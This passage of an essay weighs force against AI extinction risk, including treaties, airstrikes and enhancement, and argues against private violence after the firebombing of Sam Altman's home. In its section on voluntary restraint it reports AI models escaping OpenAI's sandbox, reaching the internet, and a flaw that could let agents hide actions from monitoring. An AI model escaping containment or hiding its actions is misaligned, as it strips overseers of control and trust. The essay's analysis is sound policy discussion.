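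The government can partly avoid this problem by choosing measures that make sense even at the 1 per cent estimate, such as a few months' pause for safety tests. If it uses the 95 per cent estimate to justify a strike, it lets the most frightened adviser decide for everyone, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

### Two precedents from climate policy

People have made a similar argument about the climate. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen suggested research into putting sulphur in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, since governments were failing to cut emissions. Supporters of such research argue that we should prepare for this kind of *geoengineering* now, because it would be a lesser evil than catastrophic warming if we ever had to choose between them.

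In 2010, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner objected that that argument begins with the emergency and leaves out how we got there. The choice would arise only because people who could have cut emissions had failed to. He also doubted that the choice would be so narrow, since we could prepare for a climate disaster in other ways, such as investing heavily in clean energy or helping refugees. And some choices may leave a moral stain on the people who make them even when the alternatives are worse.

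An AI company is in a similar position if it says it must build superintelligence first because a less careful rival will otherwise do so. The company is helping to create the race it cites as its excuse. If a rival were about to kill everyone, the company's earlier mistakes would be no reason to let that happen. But they are a reason to doubt the company's claim that it has no other choice, and to expect it to support rules that would end the race.

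The second precedent is a 2012 proposal by Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache to consider modifying humans as a way to limit climate change. People might wear a patch that made meat nauseating, take drugs that increased their empathy, or use embryo selection or hormones to have smaller children, who would eat less and use fewer resources. Liao and his colleagues calculated that making Americans 15 centimetres shorter on average would lower their metabolic rates by 15 to 18 per cent. The changes would be voluntary, perhaps encouraged by tax breaks, and might be less risky than geoengineering.

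The meat patch may not be a last resort, because anyone willing to wear it could simply stop eating meat, though it might still help someone who keeps giving in to temptation. Enhancing alignment researchers has a stronger claim to being necessary, since no amount of ordinary effort will make someone cleverer than von Neumann. Greater intelligence also benefits the child, whereas being short may not.

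However, the climate proposal has a better chance of success. Each smaller person would use a little less, so a programme that reached half its target would do about half the good. Enhancement might do no good if it produced researchers who were very clever but not quite clever enough to solve alignment, and those researchers could still speed up AI.

### Osirak and the law on preventive force

Yudkowsky cited Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, as a precedent for enforcing an AI treaty by airstrike. The attack, on 7 June 1981, killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

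The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think this right covers an attack that is about to occur (*pre-emption*), but far fewer would extend it to a danger that may develop later (*prevention*). The usual standard for pre-emption comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", leaving no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

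Israel argued that it had to act before Iraq's reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Pessimists about AI similarly argue for acting before a superintelligence is running, because nobody could stop it afterwards. Israel had also tried diplomacy with France, which supplied the reactor. But experts still dispute how useful the reactor would have been for making a bomb, since international inspectors were monitoring it. The attack failed the test of success if it drove Iraq to start a larger secret programme. It did best on proportionality, because it killed few people and couldn't provoke nuclear retaliation from Iraq.

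The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to international peace even if no one has attacked. In principle, that would allow the members of an AI treaty to act lawfully against a country that refused to join. However, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, and most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. So the Council could realistically authorise force only against countries less likely to build superintelligence.

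An unauthorised strike might still be morally right. An independent commission called NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia "illegal but legitimate", because NATO was responding to atrocities in Kosovo and had exhausted diplomacy. But 19 governments had agreed to that campaign, and the atrocities were visible. A forbidden training run might look like any other large computing job, and only one government might believe it was dangerous. Individuals would have even less authority to attack, because they answer to nobody.

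### Have ordinary measures failed?

The last-resort condition requires that no less harmful option has a reasonable chance of working. It can't require trying every alternative first, since someone could always suggest another. By the end of 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about one less harmful option, letting AI companies restrain themselves.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August after one escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September, this time for 11 days, when another model gained limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* describes how OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defences, then closed the routes they had used to escape their sandboxes and reach the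 live internet.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

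Anthropic has slowed down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants development to slow. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) adds that six METR researchers have had much the same access to new models as employees since mid-October. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model before using its results to make future models more capable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports Amodei's suggestion that a law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two waits gives some idea of how much restraint a company will accept while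 its competitors are free to carry on.

These steps are better than nothing, and some developers have also held models back. But the companies decide when to stop and when they have done enough. Earlier in the year Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would make that judgment itself. Both companies have kept releasing frontier models. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report, Anthropic released two in November.

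The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September does little to change this. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety.

Binding law has made less progress, at least in Washington, where federal legislation has largely stalled, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Since August 2025, the European Union has required makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, but neither set of rules stops anyone from building superintelligence.

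That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Several bills are already circulating:

- Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, is revising the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.
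- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* explains that companies would also have to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and that executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades.

AP found no consensus on which ideas might pass, and Trump can veto any that do. Lau and colleagues give figures of 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. With those numbers, overriding a veto would take about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

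International talks are at an even earlier stage. The United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. By Bessent's later account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. An incident channel could still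 become useful to a future inspectorate, but neither government has proposed to limit what its own companies build.

All this is good evidence that voluntary restraint won't be enough if the pessimists are right, but much weaker evidence that law and diplomacy can't work, because the two governments that matter most have barely tried them. So in late 2026 an enforced treaty might pass the test of last resort, but an airstrike would not.

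Pessimists can reply that trying these things takes time. If dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, two years of negotiation carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent. But we should count only the part of that risk that force would remove. If a campaign of strikes had a one-in-ten chance of stopping AI development for good, starting now instead of in two years would avert about one percentage point of risk, which is still 80 million lives in expectation. We have to weigh this against the deaths from the strikes, the chance of a wider war, and the likely end of any talks with the country under attack. If those talks had even a modest chance of producing a treaty that worked, losing them could easily add more than one percentage point of risk.

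### The tests applied to five measures

The table gives a judgement on each measure as of December 2026. An asterisk marks a judgement that depends on a disputed fact. The first four measures are responses to the danger from AI. Rapid development of superintelligence is mainly a response to deaths from disease and ageing, which are certain to continue without new treatments but are not caused by an attacker.

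| Measure | Real threat | Last resort | Proportionate harm | Chance of success | Proper authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary adult enhancement | Yes, if superintelligence is likely and hard to align* | Hardly needed, since volunteers mainly risk harm to themselves | Yes, if the risks are small or volunteers understand them | Poor: nobody has a method that produces large gains | Yes: the volunteer, under medical regulation |
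| Heritable enhancement | As above* | Selection: yes, as no milder method could add as much ability. Editing: not until safety research is done | Selection: probably. Editing: unknown* | Poor unless AI takes decades or a halt delays it* | Selection: parents, where the law allows. Editing: no, as no country explicitly permits it |
| Enforced treaty | As above* | Inspections and sanctions: probably. Airstrikes: no | Inspections: yes. Airstrikes: only if the risk of war is low* | Fair if inspectors can find hidden chips and research* | Strong over states that ratify; weak over others without the Security Council |
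| Secret pivotal act | As above* | No: governments have barely tried open measures | Only if the AI does what its makers intend* | Unknown, and an attempt could itself cause the disaster* | None |
| Rapid development of superintelligence | Yes: disease and ageing | No: medical research and slower development remain | Only if the risk of extinction is low, or future people count for little* | Depends on whether alignment can be solved in time* | Legal in most places, but the people at risk have authorised nobody |

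## Private violence in the name of preventing extinction

A government that bombed a data centre would have to answer for it to other states, and perhaps to its own voters, but an individual can decide to attack an AI executive without consulting anyone. Some critics say that warnings of extinction invite such attacks, and the accusation became more pressing in April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

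### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A firebomb set fire to the top of a driveway gate in San Francisco in the early hours of 10 April. Nobody was hurt. Police later arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that cameras recorded both scenes.

The courts have yet to decide the man's guilt or motive. Prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), he also threatened to kill people at the headquarters and carried a document listing AI executives and investors. According to court papers described in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), he wrote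 about AI's danger to humanity and our coming extinction.

His lawyers say he had acute psychosis. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said soon after the attack that she had seen no evidence of mental illness. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* describes the bail hearing in May, where the judge accepted that the man might be seriously ill but kept him in custody to protect the public. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can be psychotic and also believe a warning he has read. Either way, one case is weak evidence of how the warning affects other people.

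He has pleaded not guilty to eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. The second count concerns a security guard at the house, according to ABC News (2026), and the state charges carry 19 years to life. He also faces two federal charges, which carry up to 20 and 10 years. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a woman who might have helped him, but had not established that anyone had. He had not been convicted of any charge as of a hearing on 8 July, when a judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, which determines whether the state's evidence is strong enough for a trial. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026) adds that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were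 not seeking that.

Two campaign groups that describe themselves as nonviolent came under scrutiny. Pause AI lobbies and demonstrates for an international halt, and Stop AI uses civil disobedience, such as blocking office entrances. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the essay Yudkowsky published after the attack, gave a second-hand account that the suspect was openly interested in violence and that both groups had explicitly rejected it. Yudkowsky wrote that the movement's leaders were all begging their supporters to stay peaceful.

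### Does fear of extinction imply violence?

Critics make two accusations. The first is that anyone who really believed a company was about to kill their children and everyone else would surely use force to stop it, so people who say they believe this and stay peaceful are either insincere or hiding what their view implies. The second is that, whatever the belief logically implies, if enough people hear it, one of them will eventually act on it. Some critics call this "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes an attack likely even though nobody can predict who will carry it out.

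The accusation has some logic to it. On McMahan's account of self-defence, someone who sincerely believes his AI is safe can still be liable to defensive force if the AI threatens everyone. But an attack is justified only if it is also necessary and has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. Yudkowsky focuses on the chance of success, and argues that there is none.

His main reason is that everyone in the industry is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down tomorrow, Google would fire him and appoint somebody else. If Google gave up AI research altogether, its researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it could no longer afford, and Nvidia would still sell all it could make. No single researcher has the missing idea, because if one died by accident, another would find a different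 part of the solution a few months later.

Yudkowsky contrasts efforts to stop AI research with campaigns in which partial success is worthwhile. Preventing one coal-fired power station from opening leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But he argues that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5 per cent of humanity.

One reader suggested that an attacker might instead believe that Altman speeds up the race and that removing him would gain time. A little more time could help people who hope for a treaty, but an attack also makes the treaty harder to get, because it lets opponents present everyone who wants one as dangerous. Suppose humanity will die without a treaty, and campaigners have a 10 per cent chance of securing one that works. An attack that lowered their chance to 9 per cent would mean 80 million more deaths in expectation.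 So even someone who accepts the most pessimistic view of AI has a very strong reason to oppose private violence.

### Why treat lawful force differently?

Yudkowsky's opponents reply that he can hardly object to force, since the treaty he wants might need airstrikes to enforce it. He accepts that all law rests on force. But even if the law is unjust and the tax far too high, a taxpayer can find out what she owes, pay it, and be confident that nobody will shoot her. She can't protect herself this way if any stranger with a grievance might attack her.

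A private attacker could try to meet this standard by announcing his own rules, such as a promise to leave alone any executive who stopped training large models. That would make him more predictable, but other attackers could announce different rules. One might threaten companies that publish their models, and another those that keep them secret. Nobody could obey all the rules, and an executive who thought one was mistaken would have no court to appeal to. Predictable force therefore requires a short list of people who may use it and some way to settle disputes among them.

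Another reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* doubted that the list should consist only of governments, because governments can be capricious. The reader pointed to the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought a king who was violating norms he was supposed to uphold, and argued that Parliament's force was legitimate because it was faithful to those norms. The example is good evidence that governments aren't always right, but it offers little support to a lone attacker. Parliament was an assembly that could debate what to do and negotiate a settlement, and a lone attacker can't do either on anyone's behalf.

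### Is it enough to say that violence would fail?

In his essay, Yudkowsky writes mostly about whether violence works and says little about whether it is wrong. He asks how sure you would have to be that your child had cancer before you started killing puppies. He answers that it doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He chose this approach because he thought some people would not believe him if he said that those who fear extinction have morals, but that anyone could see that an attack would not save the world.

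Some readers found the approach unsatisfying. One pointed out that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman does influence AI development, so the comparison would not persuade anyone tempted to attack him. A closer comparison would be a man who kills smokers to prevent cancer. Others asked whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism if it worked. He denied having said so and referred them to his 2008 essay on why people should not trust themselves when they feel a good end justifies breaking a moral rule.

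These readers had a point, because the claim that violence is useless depends on facts about the industry that might change. If a single team were years ahead of everyone else, its members would be much harder to replace. A frightened person would also be judging those facts himself, probably without knowing much about how AI companies work. If he were told only that violence fails, he could still decide that his plan is the exception.

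Many people who share Yudkowsky's fears say that attacking Altman was wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rejects political violence outright. The case against it holds however likely AI is to cause extinction, because Altman has had no trial and no one has given a private citizen the right to sentence him. An attack on his house also endangers people who aren't building superintelligence, such as the guard or, if a fire spreads, a visitor or neighbour.

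The moral argument can also fail, because someone who thinks eight billion lives are at stake may decide that they outweigh almost any wrong. It then helps to tell him that the attack wouldn't save those lives. Each argument can persuade people whom the other doesn't, so those who want to prevent attacks have good reason to use both.

### What if the law never acts?

Yudkowsky's readers asked the harder question of what people should do if governments refuse to act, perhaps because technology companies have bought too much influence. One reader asked whether any moral principle makes violence by private citizens always wrong. Such a principle is difficult to defend, because few people would say that an enslaved person may never fight back.

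A government's failure to act doesn't make private violence more effective. Limits on AI would have to apply everywhere, and no private group could inspect the world's data centres or control the supply of chips. Yudkowsky points out that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 didn't attack the owners of uranium companies. They built a coalition and then an international system that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it despite their hostility. A commenter objected that this took Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and with AI there may be no such clear warning first. Limits on AI may therefore come too late, but violence by individuals would not bring them sooner.

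People can also do a great deal between writing to a legislator and attacking someone. Employees can resign or report dangerous practices. Protesters can block an entrance and accept arrest. One reader compared violence to a hunger strike, since both show that someone is serious enough to take a personal risk. But unlike a hunger striker, who risks her own health, an attacker mainly risks other people's lives. If every peaceful method fails, someone who is sure that disaster is coming will be in the dreadful position of having no way to prevent it, and killing an executive wouldn't change that.

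### Evidence on violent and nonviolent movements

Yudkowsky writes that statistics show that nonviolent movements are more successful, especially where the police function properly, but he cites no study. The best-known comparison, by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examined 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to participation. Far more people will join a march than an armed group, and a large, varied movement is more likely to win over officials and soldiers.

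The study is less relevant to AI than those figures suggest. Its campaigns were mass movements that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. People who want to regulate AI have a much smaller aim, and a lone attacker is not a mass movement. Some movements may also have turned to violence because their position was already hopeless, so the violence may not have caused all of the extra failures. The explanation about participation seems more useful than the percentages, because an AI treaty would need support from voters, officials and probably many AI researchers, and violence would frighten all of them.

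A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues addresses public support more directly. It combined experiments in which people read about real or invented protests and then rated the protesters' cause. The effect sizes (d) are in standard deviations.

| Type of protest | Effect on support | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | d = 0.25 | A small but clear increase |
| Violent | d = −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12) | No clear change |

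An increase of 0.25 would move a typical reader from the middle of the group to above about 60 per cent of it. The result for violence is not statistically significant, and its interval includes both a modest loss of support and a small gain, so it doesn't establish that violence backfires. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read an article, and most violent protests are much less serious than an attempt to kill someone.

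Studies of real events have found different effects on public opinion. Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white American voters towards the Republicans, who promised law and order. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, local voters became more supportive of spending on public schools. Riots can sometimes gain sympathy for a cause, but neither study was about an attack on a named individual.

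One of Yudkowsky's critics argued that the research is biased, because a violent group that succeeds may intimidate people into not calling it violent, and because few academics would want to publish a finding that violence works. As an example of successful violence, the critic cited the Weather Underground, an American group that planted bombs in the 1970s and some of whose members later got university posts. Another reader replied that success should be judged by whether the violence advanced the group's aims, not by its members' later careers.

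A third reader, who had reviewed research on protests, was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protest works and 80 per cent confident that violent protest doesn't, but only 40 per cent confident that violence backfires. That seems a fair reading of mixed evidence. The evidence gives campaigners a good reason to choose peaceful protest, but it doesn't show that violence always harms its cause.

### Should people tone down their warnings?

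People who blame warnings about AI for violence often want others to stop saying that AI companies will kill everyone. A movement can't control who hears its message. If 100 million people hear it and one in 50 million responds with violence, there will be two attacks, however sincerely the leaders condemn them.

Yudkowsky replies that leaders have a duty to ask their supporters to behave, but that nobody can reasonably expect them to succeed every time, because some people in any large population are seriously ill. He objects to letting one unstable person decide what everyone else may discuss. He adds that free criticism of AI has become more important as the systems have become more dangerous. He cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser. He thinks it could in principle have done as much damage as a hostile state.

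He also accuses some supporters of faster AI development of taunting people who fear extinction for not being violent, though he says others on their side objected. He tells young readers that the people doing this wouldn't do it if they expected violence to slow AI down. He argues that society has a reason to penalize a movement for violence committed in its name, because otherwise the movement's leaders could send assassins and then disown them. But if the penalty is too harsh, the movement's enemies gain by provoking an attack.

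Softening the warnings would also require people who believe extinction is likely to mislead the public, and would give legislators less reason to act. Campaigners would do better to give their honest estimate of the danger and be more careful about how they describe individuals. If Yudkowsky is right that Altman is replaceable, little is gained by portraying him as the sole obstacle to safety. People can still criticise him by name for his decisions, as they would a politician. But a campaigner who calls him a murderer or publishes his address adds nothing to the case for a treaty, and may help persuade someone that he is a legitimate target.
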